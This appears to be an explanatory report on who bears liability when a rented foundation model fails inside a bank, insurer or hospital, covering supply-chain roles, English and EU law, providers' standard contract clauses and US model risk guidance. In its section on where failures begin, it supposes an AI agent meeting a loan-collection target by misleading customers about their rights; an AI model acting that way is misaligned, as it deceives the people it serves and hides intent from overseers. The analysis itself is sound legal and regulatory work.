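# Who Is Liable When a Third-Party AI Model Fails Inside a Bank, Insurer or Hospital

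## The supply chain and the three kinds of responsibility

Banks, insurers and hospitals need a licence to operate, and regulators supervise them. Most do not train large AI models themselves. They rent a foundation model, which is a large model trained for general use that many different products run on, or buy a product that another firm has built on one. If the model fails and causes harm, regulators usually hold the institution responsible, while its contract with the supplier usually limits how much it can recover. The institution therefore often pays for a failure that another company could have prevented.

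Organisations commonly depend on outside models, and in UK finance this dependence is heaviest among the most important systems. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator for finance, surveyed 196 firms, including banks and insurers, for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the share was 53% among systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), the regulators cautioned that the respondents and scope differed between surveys. The shares in each survey are therefore more reliable than the change between them.

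*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals. About 77% used generative AI, the kind that writes text. Of those, 85% had tools from a third-party developer and 61% had tools from the company that supplies their electronic health records. Only 29% reported developing any of their own, and Richwine and colleagues suspect that most in-house hospital AI is really a commercial model with adjustments such as new prompts.

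### Who can see and change what

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a tool to draft discharge summaries. One summary lists double the patient's dose of blood thinner. A doctor signs it at the end of a long shift, and the patient bleeds after going home.

The chain behind that summary starts with the provider, the company that trained the foundation model and offers it to others. A cloud host, which may also be the provider, runs the model on its servers. The integrator built the discharge tool on the model and sold it to the hospital. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own business. It is a regulated deployer because it needs a licence and answers to a supervisor. The patient had no part in these arrangements. Other chains can be shorter or longer. A large bank may connect directly to the provider, and some products pass through two or three integrators.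 The EU's AI Act uses different categories, separating model providers, system providers and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out, so an integrator can count as a kind of provider under the Act.

Five parts of the system shape what ends up in the summary. In a typical arrangement the companies hold them as follows.

| Part of the system | What it is | Who can change it | Who can see it |
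|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | Provider | Provider, and in some arrangements the cloud host |
| Training data | The text and other material the model learned from | Provider; an integrator or deployer that adds further training controls only its own additions | Whoever supplied it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before any question | Provider, integrator and deployer can each add some | Each party sees its own |
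| Retrieval data | Documents that the system looks up for each task, such as the patient's record | Deployer, sometimes the integrator | Deployer and usually the integrator |
| Human review | Staff checks before anyone acts on the output | Deployer | Deployer |

Some providers publish their models' weights, which lets an integrator or a bank inspect and alter those as well. But neither can see the training data unless the provider publishes that too.

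No company in the chain sees all five parts. Each can see its own contractual partners and not much beyond them, a limit that Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues named the "accountability horizon" and that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes up. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party knows and lacks. The provider knows the model's limits and how it is known to fail, but not how a hospital will use it. The integrator adapts the model to the setting where harm happens, and is often smaller and less technically able than the provider. The deployer understands the use best but may never hear about the model's limits. The UK survey supports this for finance. About 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and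 contracts.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the regulated firm: suppliers may keep what they know confidential, a supplier may not realise it has created the risk, or the risk may appear only when parts from different suppliers interact. They conclude that the regulated firm should remain the main responsible party, but that regulation should also take account of upstream companies that shape the risk. Microsoft, which hosts and sells AI models, helped fund the work, so this conclusion, if anything, runs against the funder's interest.

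### Three kinds of responsibility

The patient's injury sets off three disputes, and each has its own rules.

The hospital's supervisor will want to know how the summary got out. An institution's licence makes it accountable to its supervisor, and buying the tool from someone else does not change that. The clearest statement of this principle comes from the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, which wrote in 2023 guidance that a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate safely and lawfully. The agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026, under which banks would still answer for what their suppliers do, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

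Liability to compensate an injured person comes from tort, the general law of civil wrongs, or from the institution's contract with its customer. In its July 2026 statement on AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered a case in which an NHS Trust, a public hospital body, buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The law firm Shoosmiths explains that the Trust could not avoid liability to that patient because its duty is non-delegable, meaning that it can hand the work to a supplier but keeps the responsibility.

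Once the hospital has paid for a harm, it will try to recover some or all of the money from another party. The right to do this is called recourse. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT regards contract as generally the primary basis for dividing liability between businesses in an AI supply chain.

A contract can settle recourse between the companies that signed it, but it cannot remove the supervisor's powers, which come from statute, or the rights of a patient who did not sign it. Even if the hospital and the integrator agree that the integrator will bear all the costs, the supervisor can still sanction the hospital and the patient can still sue it. Contracts do have a limited effect on those disputes. A right to audit the integrator helps the hospital satisfy its supervisor, and a bank can write some limits on its liability into its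 terms with its own customers, as far as consumer law permits.

Every case of this sort raises three questions: who answers to the regulator, who answers to the injured person, and who can recover the loss from whom. An English hospital would answer to its regulator and, on the UKJT's reasoning, to the patient. Whether the hospital could then recover anything from the integrator, or the integrator from the provider, would depend largely on documents that the patient has never seen.

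### The legal terms

Those documents rely on a few standard clauses. A warranty is a promise that something about the product is true. For example, the integrator might warrant that its tool copies doses from the record without altering them. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from specified kinds of claim, as when the integrator agrees to pay whatever the hospital owes to patients injured by a wrong summary. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to twelve months of fees. If the hospital pays £200,000 a year for the tool and owes the patient £3 million, under such a cap the hospital must pay £2.8 million itself. Even a generous indemnity, if it is subject to the cap, pays no more than the cap. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, makes the general point that such clauses determine how far losses pass up the chain.

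Where no contract connects the parties, negligence is the main route to compensation. According to Burges Salmon, a person is negligent if they owe another a duty of care, fall short of the required standard, and so cause foreseeable harm. A hospital that sent out AI-written summaries without anyone checking the doses would be a clear example. A claim against the model's provider is harder to make. Bristows reports that the UKJT thinks the developer of a foundation model is unlikely to owe a duty over uses that it could not foresee and that nobody further down the chain had tested sufficiently. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that it is difficult to prove the developer could have foreseen a particular one.

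Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. A patient overdosed by a defective infusion pump can claim from the manufacturer even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. The scope of strict liability varies by country. In England, strict product liability covers only tangible products, according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), so someone harmed by a model that runs on a remote server may be unable to rely on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software.

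Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. A borrower suffers only this kind of loss when a bank's model wrongly rejects them and they pay a higher rate elsewhere. Bristows explains that English negligence law generally compensates such a loss only where a "special relationship" exists, in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. A borrower will rarely have that relationship with a model provider that has never heard of them. An injured patient does not face this obstacle, so a claim against the institution's suppliers is likely to be easier in medicine than in banking.

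### Where failures begin

Where a failure started partly determines which supplier should bear the loss. Most incidents have one or more of six origins.

The simplest kind of failure is a factual error, such as giving the wrong standard dose for a drug. The provider is best placed to prevent errors in what the model learned, while the deployer has to keep the documents its system looks up correct and current. These two kinds of error are difficult to tell apart afterwards, because most models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly the next day. Unless someone saved the full input, including every document the system looked up, nobody can tell whether the error came from the model or from an outdated page in the hospital's drug manual.

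Bias is a systematic disadvantage to one group, such as a tool that quotes higher premiums to equally risky applicants from one ethnic background. Much of it starts in training data, so the provider is best placed to prevent it, but only the insurer has the results for its own applicants and can measure the pattern. System prompts can also cause bias, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add prompts that the others do not know about. An organisation that notices bias therefore cannot tell whether its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination caused it. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes how an employer and its hiring software vendor can each claim compliance while the combined system discriminates.

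An alignment failure occurs when a model pursues something other than what its developer and user intended, as distinct from making an error of knowledge or skill. Imagine that a bank tells an AI agent to raise repayments on overdue loans, and the agent does so by misleading customers about their rights. The provider is best placed to prevent this, because it decides which behaviour to reward in training and can test the model before release. The bank can only restrict what the agent may do and monitor it. Proving an alignment failure is especially hard because, from the outside, an agent that misled customers to hit a target looks much like one that misunderstood the law. Asking the model will not settle the question, since, as Reed and colleagues note, a model's explanation of its own reasoning need not be true. The provider can also reasonably argue in its defence that the bank chose a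 bad goal.

A provider may also change the model behind a product without notice, so that a tool that passed a hospital's tests in March behaves differently in June. The provider can prevent the surprise by announcing the update and keeping the old version available. To prove that the update caused harm, the hospital would have to run the old version against the new one, and it may no longer have access to the old one. A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT suggests a company is more likely to have taken on a duty of care under English law if it has actively pushed out updates to deal with risks. A supplier that does this could therefore be easier to sue than a less attentive one.

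In faulty integration, the model works as designed but the product around it does not. The discharge tool might cut off the last page of a long record, so the model never receives the note about the patient's kidneys. The integrator is best placed to prevent this by testing the whole product on realistic records. The fault can be hard to identify afterwards because each component may pass its own tests, and the integrator's code and prompts are usually confidential.

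The deployer alone is responsible for human review, including when it doesn't happen. Reed and colleagues warn that staff who approve AI suggestions may drift into rubber-stamping them, and they leave it to the regulated firm to counter this with training and procedures. Records are weak evidence of review, because a log records that the doctor clicked "approve" at 18:52 but not whether she read the dose. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have also questioned relying on such checks and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). A missed review also tends to accompany the other failures. If a hospital was supposed to check an output, every supplier in the chain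 can point out that any wrong dose that reached a patient also got past the hospital.

This leaves the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that tying a harmful output to a specific design choice takes at least the expertise and money to audit a black box, and ideally access to proprietary systems. A patient has none of these, and a hospital usually lacks the access. The paper looks for a solution in US Superfund law, which governs who pays to clean up polluted sites. In its account, each company that contributed to the pollution owes its share of the cost unless it can show otherwise. In the discharge summary case, this approach would give the provider and the integrator a reason to produce the logs and version records that the hospital cannot obtain itself.

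## The standard contract between a model provider and its business customers

A hospital or bank that wants to recover money from a model provider has to start with the contract between them, which is usually the provider's standard form. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish their forms online, and these differ more in wording than in effect. The provider promises very little about what the model will write, but agrees to defend the customer against copyright claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also limit most other claims to about a year's fees.

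Providers revise these contracts often. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are a single undated document. OpenAI divides its terms between its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, which set rules for particular products, and a general services agreement, which contains the warranty, the indemnities and the liability cap. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI issued one version of that agreement in May 2025 and replaced it with another that took effect on 1 January 2026. The exceptions to the cap are the same in both versions, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes them from the newer one.

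Microsoft's customers sign a licensing agreement, and product terms apply on top of it. Microsoft last updated one such agreement, the Online Subscription Agreement, in March 2019, and revised the general product terms, *For Online Services*, on 15 November 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) describes that revision partly as a clarification of the wording on AI output. It lists no change in the past year to the clause on high-risk use, which matters most to hospitals.

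### Clause by clause

| Clause | Anthropic (undated) | OpenAI (May 2025) | Microsoft (March 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Only that it has authority to sign and that signing breaks none of its corporate rules | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | The service will meet its service-level agreement |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
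| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its inputs and data, or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Claims about its applications, its content, or use that breaks the agreement | Intellectual property claims about its data and products, or claims from breaking the acceptable use policy |
| Excluded damages | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits and revenue | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits and revenue |
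| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid for the service in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, the customer's bills | Indemnities, violation of the other side's intellectual property |

The warranty matters as much as the cap, because a customer suing for breach of contract must identify a promise the provider broke. Suppose a bank's assistant gives users the wrong deadline for paying into a retirement account, and they lose a tax benefit. Anthropic expressly declines to promise that outputs are accurate or complete. It makes the customer responsible for deciding whether an output suits its purpose and where a human should review it. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Under those terms, the wrong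 deadline would not put Anthropic in breach of contract.

A bank that uses OpenAI has slightly stronger grounds for a claim, since it can look for a statement in the documentation that the service failed to match. But documentation tends to describe features rather than promise correct answers, and OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. Microsoft's warranty covers service levels, which mostly measure whether the service is running, and if the service falls short, the customer gets only the remedies in the service-level agreement.

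A customer cannot avoid the cap by suing for negligence instead of breach of contract. Anthropic applies its limits to contract, negligence and strict product liability claims, as far as the law permits. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence, which roughly means extreme carelessness, so a bank that could prove it would escape both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses. Anthropic's standard contract has no such exception.

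Products made for regulated sectors do not come with stronger promises. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare but instructs users to verify the information and not to rely "primarily or solely on the output" in decisions about a patient. The same terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Its tools for financial services are "for informational purposes only", and the customer remains responsible for decisions made with them. Users are also responsible for supervising agents that act on their behalf and for the actions those agents take. That clause does not distinguish an agent that followed bad instructions from one that pursued a goal nobody gave it, so the cost of an alignment failure falls first on the deployer.

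### The customer's promises to the provider

The customer's indemnity is often wider than the provider's. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer must cover third-party claims related to any application it builds on the service, while OpenAI's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims. The liability cap does not apply to either indemnity. If the customers who missed the tax deadline sued OpenAI as well as the bank, the bank would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages.

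The customer's duty to indemnify the provider has grown. Under OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated 14 November 2023, the customer's indemnity covered claims about its applications, but the only content it covered was the customer's inputs. By May 2025 it extended to "Customer Content", which in the 2023 terms meant inputs and outputs together. OpenAI's own indemnity in 2023 excluded claims arising from the customer's failure to follow laws, regulations or industry standards, which would have been an awkward condition for a bank. The 2025 agreement does not contain that exclusion.

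Microsoft's standard terms go furthest in shifting liability to the customer. A copy of the Microsoft Customer Agreement on the UK government's procurement site (Microsoft 2023) requires the customer to defend Microsoft against claims that the customer's use of a product "violates the law or harms a third party". In the product terms, Microsoft warns that it did not design its online services for uses in which a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. A customer that goes ahead with such a use must indemnify Microsoft, without a cap, against the resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft was negligent.

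In the discharge summary case, suppose the hospital had built the tool itself on Microsoft's cloud. A tool that can double a dose of blood thinner looks like a high-risk use. If the patient sued Microsoft directly and won £3 million, the hospital would owe Microsoft that sum plus Microsoft's legal costs. The hospital could contest this, because the 2023 agreement also states that it does not exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and a court might be reluctant to make a hospital pay for Microsoft's own carelessness. But the hospital would be arguing against the plain words of the clause.

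A cloud host usually takes no responsibility for another company's model bought through its platform. Microsoft, for example, accepts no responsibility for products that are not its own, and its June 2026 changes clarified which models on its platform this covers. The model's maker may also add conditions. Under Microsoft's model-specific terms, customers must not use models from Black Forest Labs, another AI developer, unlawfully or let their own users do so.

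### The copyright indemnities of 2023

Intellectual property is the one area in which providers accept open-ended liability for what their models produce. From late 2022, programmers, artists and authors sued AI companies for using their work in training. Business customers worried that rights holders would sue them next for using the output, which made the models harder to sell. In September 2023 Microsoft therefore promised to defend paying customers of its Copilot assistants against such claims, and Google and OpenAI made similar promises over the next two months.

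A complete copyright indemnity covers claims that the provider infringed copyright by training on someone's work, and claims that a particular output copies someone's work, such as a marketing text that reproduces a paragraph from a newspaper. Google Cloud and Anthropic offer both kinds of cover. Anthropic's indemnity applies to its training data and the outputs of authorised, paid use. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI put no cap on its output indemnity and promised not to weaken it materially without the customer's written consent.

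Each provider attaches conditions, and an ordinary deployment can fail some of them. OpenAI withdraws its output indemnity if the customer:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe
- disabled or ignored citation, filtering or safety features
- modified the output, or combined it with products from elsewhere
- had no right to use the input or the files it used to customise the model
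- faces a trademark claim over its use of the output in trade
- took the output from a third party's offering.

The condition on modification could exclude many claims. A bank employee who edits a letter drafted by the model has modified the output, so on a literal reading the bank loses its cover even if the edit had nothing to do with the copied passage. Anthropic's equivalent is narrower and removes cover only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination.

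Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out what a customer building a product on the Azure OpenAI service must do before any claim arises. The customer must include a system prompt telling the model not to infringe copyright, test the product for copied content, fix any significant problem and keep the test report. For general text generation, it must also switch on one filter that blocks protected text and another that blocks attempts to trick the model. If someone sues, the customer must prove that it did all this. Microsoft normally gives six months' notice of new requirements for existing products.

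Cover also depends on which product the customer used. Google's April 2026 list of indemnified services, since updated, included Gemini and other named models in their generally available versions. Earlier Google terms excluded previews from any indemnity, according to Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*. Contract wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* limits Google's output cover to services the customer pays for, which excludes free use and promotional credits. A customer that connects an outside model to Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, generally loses the copyright cover for that model's output, according to SAMexpert, a site that follows Microsoft's licensing. SAMexpert also found that Microsoft had removed a paragraph about the copyright commitment from its product terms without mentioning it in the change log, although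 the cover itself remained.

The indemnity applies only when an outsider alleges a violation of intellectual property rights, so it does not cover an output that is merely false or harmful, such as the wrong tax deadline. If an assistant falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a fraud conviction, the applicant may sue for defamation. If an insurer's model overcharges one ethnic group, members of that group may sue for discrimination. The provider has no duty to defend the customer against either claim.

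The terms give no reason for the difference, but a plausible one is commercial. The provider chose the training data and built the filters, and it would have to fight a serious copyright case about its model whether or not it had promised to help its customers, so defending them adds fairly little to its costs. The harm from a false answer depends much more on what the customer does with it. A wrong date is trivial in a draft email but expensive in a message to 40,000 savers. However, Microsoft offers copyright cover in exchange for specified tests and safeguards, and a provider could in principle do the same for some kinds of harmful output, though it would find the losses harder to predict.

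### How common these terms are

The standard contracts of a few large providers do not show what the rest of the market offers. In a broad count of online terms in 2026, ConductAtlas grouped OpenAI's exceptions to its liability cap with similar clauses at 281 of 343 platforms, or 82%. Its examples of those clauses include a disclaimer about linked websites from Teladoc, a telehealth company, and another from the retailer Target. The count shows that companies of all kinds disclaim liability online, but it doesn't measure how common such clauses are in business contracts with AI providers.

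### A $25 million failure

Suppose the bank in the earlier example pays its provider $2 million a year. The assistant gives 40,000 customers the wrong deadline, and each loses a tax benefit worth $500. The bank pays them $20 million in compensation and its supervisor fines it $5 million, so the error costs the bank $25 million.

If the bank cannot show that the provider broke a promise, it bears the full $25 million loss. If it proves a breach, the cap limits its recovery to twelve months of fees, or $2 million, and it has to absorb or insure the remaining loss of at least $23 million.

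The bank could easily do worse. The provider could argue that redress and penalties are indirect losses, which the contract excludes. If that argument succeeded, the bank would recover less than the cap. The cap itself may also be lower early in the contract, because it is based on fees the customer has already paid. If the bank pays monthly and the assistant fails three months into the first year, the cap is about $500,000, and the bank would bear the remaining $24.5 million.

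Adding an integrator creates a second contract with its own liability cap. Suppose the bank pays the integrator $2 million a year, and the integrator pays the model provider $400,000 a year for this bank's use of the model. Both contracts cap liability at twelve months of those fees. If the bank proves a breach by the integrator, and the integrator proves one by the provider, the integrator pays the bank $2 million and recovers $400,000 from the provider.

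| Who bears the $25 million | Bank | Integrator | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, no breach proved | $25m | n/a | $0 |
| Direct contract, breach proved | $23m | n/a | $2m |
| Through an integrator, both breaches proved | $23m | $1.6m | $0.4m |
| The same, but the integrator accepts a $10m cap | $15m | $9.6m | $0.4m |

In the last row, the bank persuades the integrator to accept a cap of $10 million. This reduces the bank's loss by $8 million, but the integrator bears all of that amount. The provider still pays only $400,000, or 1.6% of the total, even if the fault was in its model. The integrator might be unable to pay the remaining $9.6 million. The bank has no contract with the provider, so it would have to sue the provider in tort, where purely economic losses like this one are difficult to recover.

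Sometimes the provider also does the integration. Microsoft's 2023 agreement promised that its consultants would work with professional care and skill, but limited the remedy to redoing the work or refunding the fee. Terms that Microsoft added in August 2026 state that the customer is responsible for testing and maintaining what the consultants deliver, and for any decisions based on it.

### What large institutions negotiate

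Large institutions often ask for different terms, and the standard contracts allow amendments. Anthropic and a customer, for example, can amend Anthropic's standard contract by both signing a document that changes it.

Customers often ask for a higher liability cap for named risks, such as a data breach or a failure that causes the bank to violate regulations it is subject to. In the example, a cap of five times annual fees would be $10 million, leaving the bank with $15 million in losses. But a higher cap helps only if the provider has made a promise it can be held liable for breaking. A provider that will not guarantee correct answers may still agree to run specified tests before each release and to report known failures within a set number of days. The bank could then prove a breach if the provider skipped the tests.

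Institutions also seek an indemnity for regulatory breaches, under which the provider pays when its failure puts the institution in breach. In the example, an uncapped indemnity might cover the $20 million of redress. It is less likely to cover the $5 million penalty, because the law in some places does not let a firm pass a regulator's penalty on to someone else.

Audit rights and notice of model changes help an institution prevent a failure or prove what caused one, though they don't directly determine who pays for it. Supervisors also expect banks to seek these terms. Under OpenAI's May 2025 standard contract, a customer can request a copy of the company's latest independent audit reports once a year. Those reports cover security, so an institution can learn little from them about how often the model makes errors such as misstating a tax rule. It might ask instead for test results on its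 own type of use, incident reports and the logs of a disputed conversation.

The same form requires the provider to give notice of an update only when it materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that keeps every feature but makes the model more confident about tax deadlines would not clearly require notice. A bank could ask for ninety days' notice of any new model version, with access to the old one during that time so it can test both on the same questions.

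A negotiated clause can still fail if the standard documents override it. OpenAI states that its service terms prevail over the customer's agreement where the two conflict, and it defines "agreement" to include any other agreement governing the customer's use. Microsoft exempts its high-risk indemnity from any limit in the customer's licensing agreement. A bank or hospital that negotiates better terms therefore needs the new contract to say expressly that it overrides these clauses.

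### Why suppliers refuse, and what happens in practice

The supplier has a serious case for refusing, mainly because a fault in a model can affect every customer at once. If the wrong deadline appeared at 500 banks the size of the one in the example, the supplier would owe $12.5 billion under full liability, but $1 billion under the caps. Few companies would accept $12.5 billion of exposure in return for $1 billion a year in fees.

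Covering losses in full would also force the provider to charge more. If a $25 million failure has a 4% chance of happening each year, full cover costs the provider an average of $1 million a year, which is half of what the bank pays. Many customers use the model for low-risk work such as summarising meetings, and they would not want to pay for cover that only banks need.

The supplier can also point out that the bank chose to put the assistant in front of customers, wrote some of its instructions and decided how much of its output to check. If the supplier covered all losses, the bank would have less reason to check carefully. Anthropic's standard contract describes the limits on liability as "an essential basis of the bargain", and a customer that signs it has in effect accepted more of the risk in exchange for a lower price.

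These arguments support having a cap more strongly than they support setting it at twelve months of fees. The usual cap depends on what the customer spent, not on how much harm the product could do or whose fault the failure was. If the price of running a model halves, the same assistant talks to the same 40,000 people for $1 million a year, and the provider's maximum liability also halves. The argument about price also assumes that the bank knows roughly how likely a failure is, but the provider usually knows far more about this. A compromise would be a higher cap only for failures within the provider's control, such as an unannounced model change or a known defect it did not disclose.

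Little is known about how often customers accept the standard terms, negotiate better ones or recover any losses. Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, and Microsoft's 2023 agreement treats its own terms as confidential information. Disputes seldom become public because both Anthropic and OpenAI send most of them to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court, after the two sides have tried to settle informally. There seems to be no published decision in which a bank, insurer or hospital recovered its losses from a foundation model provider under one of these contracts. Providers could still compensate customers privately, for example by giving a large bank six months of free use after a bad failure to keep its business.

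## United States bank guidance from SR 11-7 to 2026

A bank that can recover little from its model provider has good reason to test the model before relying on it. In 2011, US regulators issued SR 11-7, which set out how banks should test their models. They rescinded it on 17 April 2026, and its replacement excludes generative AI and AI agents. US banks therefore have no model risk guidance for the foundation models they rent, although their general duty to operate safely still applies to those models.

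The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote SR 11-7 together, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Examiners assessed banks against it, although guidance like this is not law.

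### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a credit scorecard, which uses a borrower's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance that they will default within a year.

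Validation, the check by people independent of the developers, had three core parts. One was conceptual soundness, which meant examining how the model worked and why its developers had built it that way. The validator of a scorecard would read the reasons for each variable, check that the development data resembled the bank's own borrowers, and make small changes to the inputs to see whether the score moved sensibly (sensitivity analysis).

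The bank monitored the model for as long as it was in use. Only approved people could change the code, and the bank had to log every change. It compared the scorecard's results with those of other models, a check the regulators called benchmarking. It also tracked how often loan officers overrode the score, because frequent overrides suggest that a model needs revision. The bank had to validate a model again after any material change and review every model at least once a year.

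Outcomes analysis meant comparing what the model predicted with what happened. Suppose a scorecard predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default, or 300 people. If the scorecard is accurate and borrowers default independently, the number of defaults would fall between roughly 267 and 333 95% of the time. If 450 borrowers default, the bank has to find out whether the scorecard is wrong or the economy has changed.

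The regulators called their guiding principle "effective challenge". It required criticism of the model by someone objective and well informed, with enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

Banks had to apply the same principles to models they bought. The regulators told them to require vendors to provide evidence about the product's design and intended use, test results and a clear account of its limitations. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. It still had to validate its own use of the product, monitor the results against its own outcomes and plan for the vendor going out of business. The regulators called for independent validation because, they wrote, model risk "is ultimately borne by the bank as a whole".

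### How a foundation model defeats the checks

Suppose the bank in the earlier example had tried to apply SR 11-7 to the assistant that answers customers' questions about retirement accounts. The assistant runs on a foundation model that the bank uses through an interface, so the bank can send a question and receive text but can't see how the model produces it.

On a literal reading, the assistant falls outside SR 11-7's definition of a model, because "You have until 15 April" is a sentence, not a quantitative estimate. A validator could reply that the software chooses each word by calculating probabilities, which is a statistical method. Some practitioners evidently treated such systems as models, since FINOS, an industry body for open-source software in finance, told readers after the rescission to stop citing SR 11-7 as the reason a generative system needs validation. In 2011 the regulators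 also wanted a "rigorous control process" for qualitative tools outside the definition, but they did not explain what it should contain.

Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to check. A scorecard might have twenty variables, with a documented reason for each, whereas a foundation model has billions of weights that nobody chose individually. The bank also cannot check whether the training data described retirement accounts correctly. It can still do a kind of sensitivity analysis by rewording its questions, but customers can phrase a question in endless ways, and testing a few hundred phrasings reveals little about how the model will handle the rest.

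The provider controls changes to the model and often does not have to announce them, but ongoing monitoring assumes that the bank controls them. A bank that does not know about a new version cannot validate it before using it. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version, which helps until the provider retires it. *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking*, by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, lists a provider changing its model among the events that banks and regulators need to understand better.

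Other kinds of monitoring still work. The bank can put the same questions to a second foundation model, although two models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistake. SR 11-7 warned that a close match with a benchmark can give a bank false comfort. The bank can also track overrides without the provider's help. If staff review the assistant's drafts and correct one in ten, that rate is useful evidence of the assistant's quality.

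Outcomes analysis is possible where a question has one right answer, but rare errors are easy to miss. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong deadline once in every thousand answers. If the bank checks 500 answers, it has a 61% chance of finding no errors. It would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 40,000 customers ask about the deadline, about 40 will get a wrong date. These figures assume that the test questions resemble the real ones. If the error appears only when customers mention an inherited account, and no tester mentions one, the bank will not find it even with 3,000 checks.

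Many tasks have no single right answer. A person has to read both a loan file and the assistant's summary of it to judge whether the summary left out anything important. One good summary is also weak evidence that the next will be good, because the model's output varies. According to FINOS, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in Singapore that decisions made with generative AI need to be explainable and replicable, and he thought both were difficult to achieve with current systems.

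Effective challenge fails mainly because the bank's validators lack influence. They may be objective and skilled, but they cannot make the provider retrain its model. They can rewrite the system prompt, restrict the topics the assistant covers or recommend that the bank stop using it.

The instructions on vendors relied on the bank's bargaining power. Scorecard vendors sell mainly to lenders, so they have to provide what the lenders' examiners want to see, but a foundation model provider sells to every kind of business and can refuse without losing most of its customers.

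SR 11-7 allowed a bank to use a model it could not fully validate, provided that it put other controls in place, documented the problem and told senior management. In this case, the bank might have let the assistant quote deadlines only from a table that staff had approved. That would have been sensible, and perhaps enough to satisfy an examiner, but it would have left the foundation model itself largely unexamined.

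### The replacement of April 2026

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, so banks cannot rely on those either.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules are outside |
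| Which banks | All, with simpler practices at small banks | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Status | Supervisory expectations | No enforceable standards |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Evidence from vendors | Banks should require it | Banks should develop an understanding of the vendor's model |
| Loss of a vendor | Banks should have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |
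| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

A bank below the $30 billion marker may still find the guidance relevant if it uses many complex models or does business that is unusual for its size.

Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. According to a footnote, they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank simply for having no inventory of its models, but could still step in if the bank had made billions of dollars of loans using an untested scorecard.

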